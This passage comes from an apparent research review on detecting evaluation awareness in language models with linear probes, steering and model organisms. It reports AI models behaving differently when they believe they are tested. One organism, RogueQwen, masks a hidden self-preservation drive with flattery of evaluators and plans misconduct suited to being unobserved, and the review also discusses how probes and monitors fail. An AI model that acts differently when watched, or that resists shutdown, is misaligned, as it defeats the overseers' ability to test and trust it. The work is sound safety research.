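Researchers looking for hallucinations have also concentrated on late steps. Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *HIVE*, recorded the last eight denoising steps of LLaDA and Dream on short factual questions. They saved activations from the final answer position and from up to 16 positions that had just changed, then trained a selector to pick 16 combinations of step and layer. A separate language model used these activations to judge the answer. Its AUROC was 1.7 to 4.6 points higher than that of the same kind of judge given only the question and answer, which suggests that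 the hidden states add information to the text. But the selector was given only these late steps, so the result doesn't show whether earlier ones are more useful. The detector in *DynHD* (2026) could weight steps across the whole process and put most weight on the last ones, but it used the model's uncertainty rather than a probe on its hidden states.

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to the standard one for evaluation-awareness probes. They had six diffusion models write code and labelled each attempt by whether it passed its unit tests. The probe was a difference of means between passing and failing attempts, with activations averaged over the answer tokens. They compared only attempts at the same problem, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising easy problems. Peak AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across the models.

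Surface style doesn't fully explain these scores. When Miglani and colleagues made small edits to programs, such as changing < to <=, a probe on the model DiffuCoder still distinguished passing versions from failing ones, with AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two benchmarks.

However, the probe barely outperformed the model's own confidence. On 95 attempts at 19 problems, it scored 0.842, while the average uncertainty of DiffuCoder's token predictions scored 0.838. The gap is too small to interpret, especially since Miglani and colleagues chose the layer using the same scores. They also probed DiffuCoder at the last denoising step, so the result doesn't show how early correct and incorrect programs become distinguishable. For evaluation awareness, a comparable baseline would be the probability the model gives to "test" when someone asks it directly.

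Editing the hidden states did not improve the code. In one experiment, 43.3% of DiffuCoder's programs passed their unit tests without edits, compared with 38.8% with the probe direction added and 29.8% with it subtracted. Edits using random directions averaged 42.9%. In another experiment, with 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without edits, 14 with the direction added at all answer positions and 5 with it subtracted. When the edits were limited to positions that were still masked, it solved 15 with the direction added and 10 with it subtracted. Edits may do less damage at those positions, but 30 tasks are too few to be sure.

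If the prompt reveals that the model is being tested, the first denoising step is the natural place to look for evaluation awareness, as with harmful requests. But a model might recognise a test only after working through part of a suspiciously neat problem, and the information would then appear in a later draft.

### How much changes between steps

If hidden states barely changed from one step to the next, readings at a few steps would cover the whole process. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how similar these states are in LLaDA-8B on ten maths problems, with the same settings as the example (128 positions over 64 steps in blocks of 32). Cosine similarity averaged 0.93 between neighbouring layers within a step and was about 0.96 to 0.99 between the final-layer states of consecutive steps.

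The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it averages over the prompt and every answer position up to the end of the current block. With a prompt of 100 tokens, that makes 132 positions in the first block, and only two of them turn from masks into words at each step. If those two changed completely and the other 130 not at all, the average similarity would be

(130 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 132 ≈ 0.985

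The measurements are therefore consistent with a complete change at the positions the sampler has just filled. *CAI-DLLM* (2026) also reports that tokens settle at different steps. Some of Hazimeh and colleagues' probes did much worse when applied at another step, so a high average similarity does not guarantee that a probe will transfer.

The evidence is clearer on which layer to probe within a step. Zhong and colleagues applied the model's output layer to each intermediate state and found that deeper layers predicted the final answer better, at both masked and filled positions. Miglani and colleagues' probes also generally did best beyond the early layers.

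Zhong and colleagues then changed the model to keep its hidden states between steps, feeding the final-layer states from one step into the first layer of the next. This raised LLaDA-8B-Instruct's score on Countdown, a number puzzle, from 21.5% to 29.3%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 25.4%. In such a model, saved drafts are no longer enough to recompute the activations, and a conclusion about being tested could pass from step to step without appearing in any draft.

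### Models that loop within each step

Some diffusion models also loop, so researchers have to choose both a denoising step and a loop iteration to probe. Lee, Hong and colleagues (*Looped Diffusion Language Models*, 2026) trained a 12-layer masked diffusion model with 170 million parameters that repeats its second and third layers up to 12 times per step. With 12 repeats, each step has 10 + 24 = 34 layer applications, so 64 steps produce 2,176 activations per position. Extra loops increased the attention between masked positions and helped most at intermediate noise levels, so partly filled drafts are a sensible place to compare iterations.

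*Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* (Utpala, Lai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a model that starts from random words instead of masks and can revise any position at any step. With no masked share to match on, the researcher would have to match on the noise level, which a probe could easily detect because the model receives it as an input. The paper's sampler can also stop looping once the hidden state settles, which cut iterations by 26% to 35% on multiple-choice tasks. The number of iterations can then depend on the prompt, so the researcher would need to match on that too.

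### A reading schedule

The following schedule for masked diffusion models is inferred from the studies of progress, harmful requests and errors. Nobody has tested it on evaluation awareness.

| When to read | Positions to average | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Before adding masks | Prompt tokens | Recognition of the test from the prompt alone |
| First step, 100% masked | First 16 answer positions | The same information as it affects the planned answer |
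| At 75%, 50% and 25% masked | Next 16 masked positions and, separately, all filled positions | Recognition that develops as the model writes |
| One extra run on the finished answer | Answer tokens without padding | Information that depends on the complete answer |

The researcher should train a separate probe for each row, masked share and kind of position, which makes nine per layer. Reasonable choices of layer are one near the middle, one about three quarters of the way up, and the last. That gives 27 read sites, compared with 262,144 for reading every layer, step and answer position of LLaDA in the example. Even with 27 sites, the researcher needs to apply the same correction for multiple searches as in looped models.

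The answer window should match the length of the answers. If the answers are only 20 tokens long, the masked positions in the third row will all turn into padding, and a probe there will mostly measure how the model represents the end of a text. For the partly filled drafts, the researcher should repeat the readings with fixed drafts. If a probe separates the prompts only when the model writes its own answers, the difference may be visible in the words, so the researcher should next compare the probe with a classifier that reads the prompt and the draft.

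## Checking the probe against behaviour when the model says nothing

A probe that correctly detects how a model classifies a prompt is still scored as wrong whenever the model misclassifies a test as real use, or a real request as a test. Crossing format with context does not solve this, because the labels still record how the experimenter classified each prompt.

### Why a perfect probe can score 0.75

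Suppose a model believes it is being tested on 70 of 100 test prompts and on 20 of 100 deployment prompts. A probe that detects this belief perfectly outputs 1 for those 90 prompts and 0 for the rest. Scoring the probe against the context labels means comparing its output on each test prompt with its output on each deployment prompt, which gives 10,000 pairs.

| Outcome | Pairs | Credit per pair |
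|---|---|---|
| Test prompt scores higher | 70 × 80 = 5,600 | 1 |
| Both score 1 | 70 × 20 = 1,400 | ½ |
| Both score 0 | 30 × 80 = 2,400 | ½ |
| Deployment prompt scores higher | 30 × 20 = 600 | 0 |

The AUROC is (5,600 + 700 + 1,200) / 10,000 = 0.75. In general, if the model believes it is being tested on a share p of the test prompts and a share q of the deployment prompts, a perfect reader scores

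AUROC = ½ (1 + p − q)

If every test prompt has lettered options and no deployment prompt does, a detector of lettered options gets an AUROC of 1.0 against the context labels on the same data. A researcher who ranks probes by that score would therefore keep the format detector and discard the probe that reads the model's belief perfectly. Scoring against belief reverses the ranking. The belief probe gets 1.0, while the format detector gets about 0.75 because it flags 70 of the 90 prompts where the model believes it is in a test and 30 of the other 110.

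The format detector and the perfect reader are easiest to tell apart among prompts with the same context label. The format detector gives all 100 test prompts the same score, so its AUROC against the model's belief is 0.5, while the perfect reader's is 1.0. Validation therefore needs a label for what the model believed on each prompt, and it should compare prompts of the same kind.

Asking the model is an unreliable way to get that label, because the question changes the input and may introduce the idea of a test. Spontaneous remarks are also unreliable. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's tests of two Claude models, in which Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations when asked after the interaction and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

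### Type hints as a sign of belief

Researchers can avoid both problems by training a model organism to do something visible whenever it classifies the context as a test. The behaviour then gives each prompt a label, which a good probe should predict.

Hua and colleagues, who wrote the 16 prompt pairs used in several of the probes above, built the best-known example from Llama Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained it on synthetic documents, invented texts describing a world where the desired facts are true. *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, by Kroiz, Kocher and Hua, lists three of these facts: the model writes Python type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a function takes) during evaluation but not in deployment, it uses emojis with real users but avoids them with evaluators, and a fictional company called Wood Labs is always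 an evaluator, whatever else the prompt contains. Hua and colleagues then strengthened the type-hint habit by repeatedly sampling answers and training the model on those that contained type hints.

To test whether an internal direction controlled the behaviour, they steered the organism with the difference of means from their prompt pairs. Steering towards deployment reduced the use of type hints during evaluations. They had computed the direction on the original model, before it had learned any connection between tests and type hints, so the direction could not simply be a "write type hints" direction. Kroiz and colleagues repeated the steering on the organism after it had been trained on the documents alone. Steering made type hints more or less common depending on its direction, both with and without written reasoning. They discarded about 17% of the responses in the condition without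 reasoning because the model reasoned anyway.

### Three routes from the test to the behaviour

A later experiment on a simpler version of the organism measured how much of the behaviour depends on the model mentioning the test. This model learned from its documents only that evaluators like professional formatting with type hints, while ordinary users prefer plain code. With reasoning on, it used type hints in about 70% of its answers when the prompt described an evaluation and about 12% when it described deployment. Nearly all of the extra answers with type hints came with written remarks about being tested. When prompted to answer without reasoning, the model made almost no such remarks, but it still used type hints in about 25% of answers to evaluation prompts and 11% of answers to deployment prompts.

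The experimenter also tried regenerating the reasoning until it no longer mentioned a test. About half of the resulting answers still had type hints, which is more than in the condition with no reasoning at all. This suggested three routes from the prompt to the behaviour:

- **Explicit:** the model writes that it is being tested, then acts on it.
- **Implicit:** the reasoning never mentions a test but is still shaped by one, for example by dwelling on "professional standards".
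- **Latent:** the behaviour doesn't pass through the written reasoning at all.

The experimenter roughly estimated that the explicit route added about 60 percentage points to the use of type hints when the model reasoned normally, and that the implicit and latent routes added about 15 points each after regeneration. These figures depend on particular prompts, and most other wordings produced much less of the behaviour.

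In a continuous-thought model, latent tokens could replace the written reasoning of the explicit route. Whether they do may depend on how many steps the inference takes. With reasoning switched off, Hua and colleagues' full model organism no longer used more type hints with the Wood Labs cue than in deployment. It still used more when the prompt openly described an evaluation (15% against 6%). The Wood Labs cue requires two steps, from the company to its role and from the role to the type hints, and the organism apparently had to write out its reasoning to take them. Loops or latent tokens might let a model take both steps without writing, so this kind of cue is well suited to testing hidden reasoning.

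In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams regenerated parts of the reasoning until a monitor found no mention of testing. In their Nemotron model organism, type hints were still 7.0 percentage points more common in test than in deployment contexts. In a smaller organism built on Qwen3.5, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. Because the results differed so much between two organisms trained for the same habit, neither figure can be used to estimate how much silent awareness a natural model has.

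Montoya and colleagues also trained linear probes on non-coding contrasts between testing and deployment, then applied them to coding tasks where the model no longer mentioned testing. On response tokens, the AUROC was 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5. This is good evidence that the probes did not depend on coding content or on written remarks about testing. But the 0.81 probably measures how well the probe predicted context labels, not type hints. With equal numbers of test and deployment prompts and a gap of only 7 points in type-hint use, even a probe that identified the context perfectly could score no more than 0.76 at predicting type hints.

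### How noisy behaviour lowers the score

That limit applies to any behaviour the model shows only some of the time. Take the simpler organism, and suppose it always believes what the prompt tells it. With 100 prompts of each kind and reasoning switched on, it uses type hints on 70 test prompts and 12 deployment prompts. A perfect reader of belief then flags 70 of the 82 answers with type hints and 30 of the 118 without, so its AUROC against type hints is

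½ (1 + 70/82 − 30/118) ≈ 0.80

With reasoning switched off, the rates of 25% and 11% give only 0.62. A researcher could easily reject a perfect probe at that score.

Sampling more answers per prompt helps. If every prompt in a group has the same underlying rate of type hints, the number of hints in 20 silent answers per prompt would separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.88. The researcher can then test whether the probe predicts how often a prompt produces the behaviour. A cleaner solution is to train the model to show a behaviour almost always when it believes it is being tested and almost never otherwise.

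### When the behaviour is only a reflex

A reliable behaviour can still be a bad label if the model has learned to respond to a cue without drawing any conclusion from it. An experiment showed how differently two organisms can behave in this respect. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to be more likely to produce one text than another. The experimenters paired reasoning that mentioned being tested or deployed with the same reasoning minus those sentences, and trained both organisms to prefer the cleaned version. Each organism was trained on roughly 500 pairs, none of which mentioned the behaviour the experimenters later measured.

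In the first organism, from Hua and colleagues, mentions of being evaluated fell from 22% to almost none on prompts with the Wood Labs cue, and type hints fell from 14% to 3%. The second, RogueQwen, has a hidden drive to preserve itself, which it covers with extreme flattery when it suspects an evaluation. After two rounds of training, its mentions of being evaluated fell from 99% to 67%, but its rate of flattery stayed between 86% and 89%. Even when it treated the scenario as real in its reasoning, the share of flattering answers rose from 19% to 69%.

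RogueQwen might still have recognised the tests and just stopped writing about them. The experimenters think it more likely flattered evaluators by reflex, because its developers had trained it to do so even with reasoning switched off. Its reasoning also suggests a reflex. Plans for misconduct that suited an unobserved model rose from 8% to 25%, although the training had not rewarded them, and the answers that followed were just as flattering. The training also did some general damage, leaving about 12% of RogueQwen's responses and 17% of the other organism's unfinished.

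If the flattery is a reflex, a probe that detects the words of an audit notice would predict it very well without detecting any belief. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) found the same weakness in work on lie detection. In seven families of public model organisms, they found limited evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so a model may have learned only which answer to give.

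Their remedy was to check whether a belief affects tasks outside the training data. One of their model organisms secretly believes that the user is female. It used feminine word forms when translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. A similar check for evaluation awareness could use two behaviours taught in separate documents, such as Hua and colleagues' type hints and emojis. If both behaviours change on prompts that the model takes for tests, including kinds of prompt that appeared in neither set of documents, a shared belief becomes a better explanation than two separately learned responses.

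A probe can also predict the behaviour by detecting the model's decision to act instead of the recognition that led to it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates the two in a fine-tuned model organism, using "context probes" for recognising the situation and "behaviour probes" for choosing the action. Hua and colleagues largely avoided this problem by building their probe on the model before it was trained to show the behaviour.

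### Ten probes against the § sign

Donnelly and colleagues designed their § organism for this kind of validation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about the X100 series, a fictional family of models whose members put a § in their answers when they believe they are being evaluated. After this training, the model reasoned at length about whether to add the sign, so they had another model edit such passages out of its reasoning. They then trained the organism on the edited versions, first as plain examples and then with DPO. In the main tests, the system prompt tells the model that it belongs to the X100 series.

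The rate of § depends strongly on what the model is told about its situation. Telling it "You are not currently being evaluated" cut the rate on MMLU exam questions from 99.7% to 0.1%, and to below 1% on all the other data sets. Telling it that it was being evaluated raised the rate on HarmBench's harmful requests from 5.0% to 94.3%. Telling it that an enterprise customer was using it had little effect, and 98.3% of MMLU answers were still marked. This makes sense, because a deployed model can also be tested.

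On simulated office scenarios with opportunities for blackmail and similar misconduct, the rate of § was 0.4% even when the prompt announced an evaluation. A missing § therefore does not show that the model is unaware in these scenarios, which are among the tests where awareness matters most.

The strongest probe had a median AUROC of 0.661, but its results varied widely between data sets. The table compares this probe with the one from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs, which had a median of 0.485 at the same position, just before the reasoning. BBH is a set of reasoning puzzles, and the last two sets in the table contain prompts with hints that they are tests.

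| Data set | Strongest probe | 16-pair probe |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |

The high BBH scores are suspect because the BBH prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.973. On EvalAwareBench and Triggers, neither probe did detectably better than chance. In the remaining dataset, WildChat, users sometimes paste in exam questions, so a bag-of-words baseline would help show whether the probes detect anything beyond wording.

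Donnelly and colleagues also scored 12 neutral directions, choosing their layers in the same way. For each data set, they took the 95th percentile of the neutral directions' scores. At this position, the median of those percentiles across the four data sets was 0.692, higher than the best probe's 0.661. Twelve directions give only a rough percentile, but the best of ten probes was evidently no better than a neutral direction that scored well by chance. Other ways of reading the activations did not do much better. The best of 22 readouts from a method that translates activations into likely words reached a median of 0.717, and a model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.632.

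Noise in the § is unlikely to explain these results, because the sign appeared consistently when Donnelly and colleagues sampled new answers to the same prompts. But fine-tuning may have moved the relevant direction. Donnelly and colleagues built all the probes on the original Qwen, and Duan found that fine-tuning often degrades an old probe. Training a new probe on the organism, with the § as the label, and testing it on new data sets would show whether the information is still linearly readable. This probe could be detecting the plan to write a § rather than awareness, so a high score would only set an upper limit on what a probe for awareness could achieve.

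These results don't contradict Montoya and colleagues' higher scores. Those probes had to separate contexts built to look like testing from contexts built to look like deployment, whereas Donnelly and colleagues' probes had to tell which prompts within one data set the model would treat as tests. The second task is closer to what a monitor has to do. The 16-pair direction also shows that a direction can steer a model without being useful for detection. Adding it to the activations raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, but it was useless for predicting where the sign would appear.

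### Is trained-in awareness too easy to read, or too hard?

Critics often say that model organisms are unrealistically easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The way finetuning changed activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text often revealed the topic of the finetuning. An AI investigator given these clues identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. This is probably because the training examples all shared a theme, which shifted the model's activations on every input.

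A uniform shift matters less for an evaluation-awareness probe than for a search for hidden training, because moving every score equally leaves the AUROC unchanged. The training method could still matter in other ways. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that models trained on descriptions of their hidden behaviour confess to it more readily than models trained on demonstrations. Hua et al. and Donnelly et al. both began with descriptions, so their model organisms may represent the behaviour more explicitly than a natural model would.

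Other evidence suggests that model organisms can be hard to read. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors that use activations or token probabilities. Median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers) was 0.81–0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but 0.50–0.65 on organisms trained to lie. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to build 61 organisms with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched how often the models showed each quirk, so differences in readability should come mainly from the training. A tool that answers questions about activations led to the right quirk in 41.1% of cases, but in 16.3% for models trained on the outputs of these organisms.

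No training method consistently made the quirk easiest to find across quirks and base models. Mixing in unrelated data, which *Narrow Finetuning* recommends, sometimes made a quirk easier to find. These experiments used models of about a billion parameters and looked for a fixed quirk, not a state that changes from prompt to prompt, so the figures don't carry over directly. They are still a good reason not to rely on a single model organism. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing organisms made with several training methods and matched for how often they show the behaviour, including some trained on another organism's outputs.

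A marker organism partly answers both criticisms, because training needs to add only the link from awareness to the marker, and the awareness itself can come from the original model. Donnelly and colleagues tested this by comparing the organism's use of its marker, §, with remarks in the original Qwen's reasoning. Where Qwen had remarked that a question looked like a test, the organism marked 72.4% of its answers, compared with 16.5% elsewhere. But where Qwen had suspected that the user's purpose was to evaluate it, the organism marked only 10.6%, compared with 23.7% elsewhere. The organism is therefore a reasonable stand-in for studying how a model recognises exam questions, but a poor one for studying how it recognises a staged safety test.

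*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more generally that fine-tuning does not remove the problem of establishing what a model believes. The problem is no easier in models that weren't trained to show evaluation awareness. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, found with a tool that turns activations into text, where the model apparently believed it was being evaluated without saying so. These cases are useful evidence that silent awareness occurs without training for it, but the tool also reads activations, so its descriptions can't serve as an independent check on a probe.

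### Adding a twin that reasons in words

A hidden-reasoning organism needs one more safeguard, because nobody can read its reasoning to see why it produced the marker. The researcher can train two versions from the same starting model, with the same prompts and marker. One, the verbalising twin, writes out its reasoning, while the other reasons in hidden states.

The twin's text shows which cues lead to the marker and reveals shortcuts, such as a rule that lettered options mean §. It also includes sentences where the suspicion of a test first appears, which a continuous-thought model cannot supply. Donnelly and colleagues built their strongest probe from activations just before such sentences. A researcher could build the same kind of probe on the twin and apply it to the silent version, using a transfer matrix to find where it works.

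However, the twin's remarks are weak labels for individual prompts. The original Qwen, which served as a rough twin for the § organism, remarked on test-like questions in about one trace in ten. Given the rates of 72.4% and 16.5%, these remarks would predict the § with an AUROC of only about 0.65 over all the data sets combined. Cooney and colleagues also point out that checking a belief through written reasoning favours models whose beliefs show up in writing. This is partly why a judge that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 in their tests. Comparing a probe with a transcript reader on the twin would be similarly unfair to the probe.

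The cue should require hidden computation. A researcher could extend the Wood Labs idea to 40 invented companies, 20 evaluators and 20 ordinary customers, and use synthetic documents to teach the model which are which. The researcher would then build the probe on prompts that mention half of the companies and test it on prompts that mention the other half. A classifier based on word counts can memorise the names in the first half but should score about 0.5 on the new ones. A probe that succeeds on the new names must be using what the model has learned about the companies, unless the names contain a pattern.

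### Building the pair on each architecture

The closest published model is Ramjee's, in which a second trigger token shows whether the first has put the model into a harmful state. The designs below adapt existing methods to evaluation awareness.

**Continuous-thought models.** Coconut's staged training starts from a model that writes its reasoning. The researcher can write reasoning that names the company, recalls its role, concludes that the prompt is or isn't a test, and then does the task. A copy saved before latent tokens replace the first written step can serve as the verbalising twin. It should receive as much further training as the silent version, but on written reasoning. Ramjee drew 30% of the examples at each stage from earlier stages to prevent forgetting, so the final model may still be able to write its reasoning when it gets no latent tokens.

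CODI is even more convenient because the same network learns both written and latent reasoning, so the comparison needs no second set of weights. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison when they disturbed both kinds of reasoning in the same way to see which affected the answers. GPT-2, which Ramjee used, is probably too weak to recognise a test from natural cues, but it might recognise one from the invented companies.

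**Recurrent-depth models.** Ouro-Thinking already writes its reasoning, so Donnelly and colleagues' method should need few changes. After training the model on the synthetic documents, the researcher makes two copies, then trains one on reasoning that mentions the test and the other on the same reasoning with those mentions removed. The researcher should first check that the original model ever remarks on tests, since Ouro has at most a tenth of the parameters of Donnelly and colleagues' model, so it may not. The silent copy should also answer without any written reasoning. Kroiz and colleagues recommend blocking the token that opens the reasoning, because instructions alone did not stop their model from thinking. If a marker still follows the company's role, it must depend on computation inside the loop or in the layers around it.

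In a diffusion model, the twin's answer window has room for reasoning before the answer, while the silent version's has room only for the answer. Both can learn from ordinary fine-tuning on partly masked examples. The model could fill in the marker at the first denoising step, and every other position could then attend to it. Reserving the last block of the answer for the marker delays this, but even a masked marker position can contain the plan to write a §, and other positions can attend to that plan. Because a standard diffusion model keeps only its draft between steps, the researcher can remove the marker's block from each saved draft, run the model again and take the probe's readings from that run.

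In all three designs, researchers can also measure when the model recognises the evaluation. In a diffusion model, they can record the probability of § at the marker's position after every denoising step. In Ouro, they can stop the loop after each iteration at the point where the model chooses between § and another token. In a continuous-thought model, they can insert the end marker early and check whether the answer contains §. Suppose an Ouro organism gives § a probability of 5% after one iteration and 90% after two on prompts from an unfamiliar evaluator. A probe for awareness should then also improve between those iterations. If it scores just as well after the first, it is probably detecting features of the prompt rather than the model's recognition of the evaluation.

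## Checking whether the probed direction affects what the model does

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. In CODI, for example, a probe could still read the intermediate result at the sixth latent position after that result had stopped affecting the answer. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

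### Steering, removal and swapping

Let h be the activation at one read site, u the probe direction scaled to length 1, and m the average length of activations at that site. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + α × m × u

A positive strength α pushes towards "test" and a negative one towards "deployment". Removal subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction, which sets the probe's score to zero:

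h′ = h − (u · h) × u

Removing the direction sets every score to zero, which may be far outside the normal range. If test prompts score about 12 and deployment prompts about 10, for example, it is safer to set every score to 11, the midpoint.

In a swap, the researcher runs two matched prompts and copies the activation from one run into the other. A narrower version copies only the activation's component along the probe direction. In the invented model with three-entry activations, test prompt B has the activation (2, 2, 0), deployment prompt C has (2, 1, 3), and the probe direction u is (2/3, 1/3, −2/3).

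| Change to prompt B | New activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2, 0) | 2 |
| Steering with α × m = 1 | (2.67, 2.33, −0.67) | 3 |
| Removal | (0.67, 1.33, 1.33) | 0 |
| Swap with C along u only | (0.44, 1.22, 1.56) | −0.33 |
| Full swap with C | (2, 1, 3) | −0.33 |

The methods support different conclusions:

| Method | If the behaviour changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | A push along this direction can affect the behaviour | The push may have been too weak or in the wrong place |
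| Removal | The model needed something along the direction, or the edit damaged it | The model may have another copy of the information |
| Swap | The difference between the prompts at this site can drive the behaviour | The behaviour may depend on other sites |

A positive steering result is the easiest to over-interpret, because steering can produce activations that never occur naturally. A null result from any of the methods applies only to the site, strength and behaviour tested.

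### Probing and steering open models

Nayan and colleagues probed 35 open models with difference-of-means directions and scored these probes on SAD. The highest AUROC was 0.8601, at layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, though a word count scores higher on the same dataset. The best layer had a median relative depth of 0.46. In their layer-by-layer results, 15 of 36 peaks are past the midpoint, although they write that very few models peaked there. In all three sizes of Gemma 3 that they probed, the base model peaked at a later layer than its chat version.

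Models with a stronger probe signal were not better at recognizing tests. Nayan and colleagues also asked the models whether each of 500 chat transcripts came from an evaluation or real use. Across models, the correlation between the probe's best AUROC and the AUROC of the model's own answers was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero.

They then steered three models at a single layer while asking about the transcripts. The best probes on these models had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.78, yet steering changed the AUROC of the models' answers by at most 0.017. AUROC is a poor measure of steering, because it would not change if steering made a model equally more likely to answer "evaluation" on every transcript. The small change is therefore not strong evidence that the models don't use the information the probes read.

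In a larger intervention on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Nayan and colleagues added or subtracted the probed direction at layers 4, 9 and 15 together, with a strength of 0.8, and compared the effect with that of a random direction of matching size.

| Condition | AUROC | "Evaluation" answers on tests | "Evaluation" answers on real chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.676 | 78.7% | 67.1% |
| Probe direction added | 0.552 | 85.2% | 82.8% |
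| Random direction added | 0.685 | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Probe direction subtracted | 0.601 | 51.8% | 46.3% |
| Random direction subtracted | 0.608 | 84.9% | 78.6% |

Subtracting a random direction lowered the AUROC almost as much as subtracting the probe direction did, and it raised the share of "evaluation" answers nearly as much as adding the probe direction did. Nayan and colleagues nevertheless say that random directions reproduced none of the effects. A random direction has no natural sign, so the fair comparison is with its larger effect, whether it is added or subtracted. The best evidence here that the probe direction affects the model's answers is the fall to 51.8% and 46.3%, which the random direction did not match.

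Adding the probed direction, which pushes the model towards "evaluation", also made it handle harmful requests less safely. The success rate of 200 HarmBench attacks rose by 7.5 percentage points, whereas adding a random direction lowered it by 2.5. One would expect the opposite from a model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested.

Steering also somewhat reduced the model's general performance. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.8% to 81.8% with the direction added and to 82.9% with it subtracted, and MMLU scores fell by 1 to 2 points. Nayan and colleagues don't report these figures for random directions. They conclude that steering has to act on several layers to have an effect, but they tested one layer on Gemma and Qwen models and three layers on Llama, so the difference could come from the models rather than the number of layers.

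### Representation and speech in six models

Heidari and colleagues tested whether their probes predicted verbalised awareness. Six models each wrote three responses to 1,000 MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored the text from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it thinks it is being tested). At least 93.9% of responses from every model scored 0. The absolute correlation between the probe's score and GPT-5.4's score was below 0.19 at every layer of every model.

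That number is less damning than it sounds, because a rare behaviour limits the correlation. If a share p of responses contain any sign of awareness, then treating the judge's score as yes or no gives approximately

correlation = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

Only 0.17% of Nemotron's responses had a score above 0, so even a perfect probe would have a correlation of about 0.07. For Qwen3-32B, where the share was 5.3%, the reported peak correlation of 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 (or 0.26, if the sign was reversed). However, random directions reached 0.134 on the same model, an AUROC of about 0.67, and they did at least as well as the probe in four of the six models. The probes were therefore poor predictors of what the models said, but the comparison with random directions is much better evidence of this than the low correlation.

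The Nemotron results also depended heavily on which tokens the probe read. At the last prompt token, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and was near chance after that. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all prompt tokens instead, the AUROC in the middle and late layers was about 0.3, which means the probe separated the two classes but with the sign reversed. The sign also depended on the benchmark, and the threshold they had set using GSM8K and TruthfulQA gave below-chance accuracy on MASK. Anyone steering at those layers would therefore not know in advance which sign of the probe direction pointed "towards test".

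Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models, one layer at a time. Steering towards evaluation raised the average judge score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Steering the other way had smaller effects and did not consistently lower the score, which was already close to zero. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and returned empty answers at some layers when the steering was strong.

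These results show that the direction can influence what a model says, even though the direction's score rarely predicts what the model says. They don't show that the model came to believe it was being tested, because a direction built from prompts that mention "an AI evaluator" may just make words about testing more likely. Heidari and colleagues describe random-direction controls for their probes and correlations, but not for the steering. Behaviour that doesn't mention testing is a better outcome to measure. For example, Hua and colleagues' steering changed their model organism's use of type hints.

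Olmo's training checkpoints give clearer evidence that the same probe direction can affect behaviour differently after further training. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and in the final reasoning model were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. At 7B, the response to steering still grew from stage to stage. At 32B, it was strongest in the base model, fell after fine-tuning and partly recovered in the reasoning model.

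### Suppressing awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic both measured and suppressed evaluation awareness in a much more capable model. It first removed audit transcripts in which the scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then used a tool that turns activations into text to read the activation at the colon after "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its coming reply. A judge model looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the tool's output and, separately, in what Mythos Preview had written.

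No awareness showed in 83.0% of the audit turns, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, most of it unverbalised. In one case, Mythos Preview gently offered crisis-line details to a credit union customer who seemed to be planning for their own death. In its reasoning, the model treated the customer as a person in distress, while the tool's output described "an AI safety test scenario".

As a control, Anthropic applied the same method to about 2,700 turns of real coding work by its own staff, and only seven (about 0.3%) showed unverbalised awareness. The low rate is encouraging, but Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more common in real situations with higher stakes. A difference-of-means probe agreed only weakly with the text descriptions. Anthropic calls the probe "somewhat noisy" and had more confidence in cases that both methods flagged.

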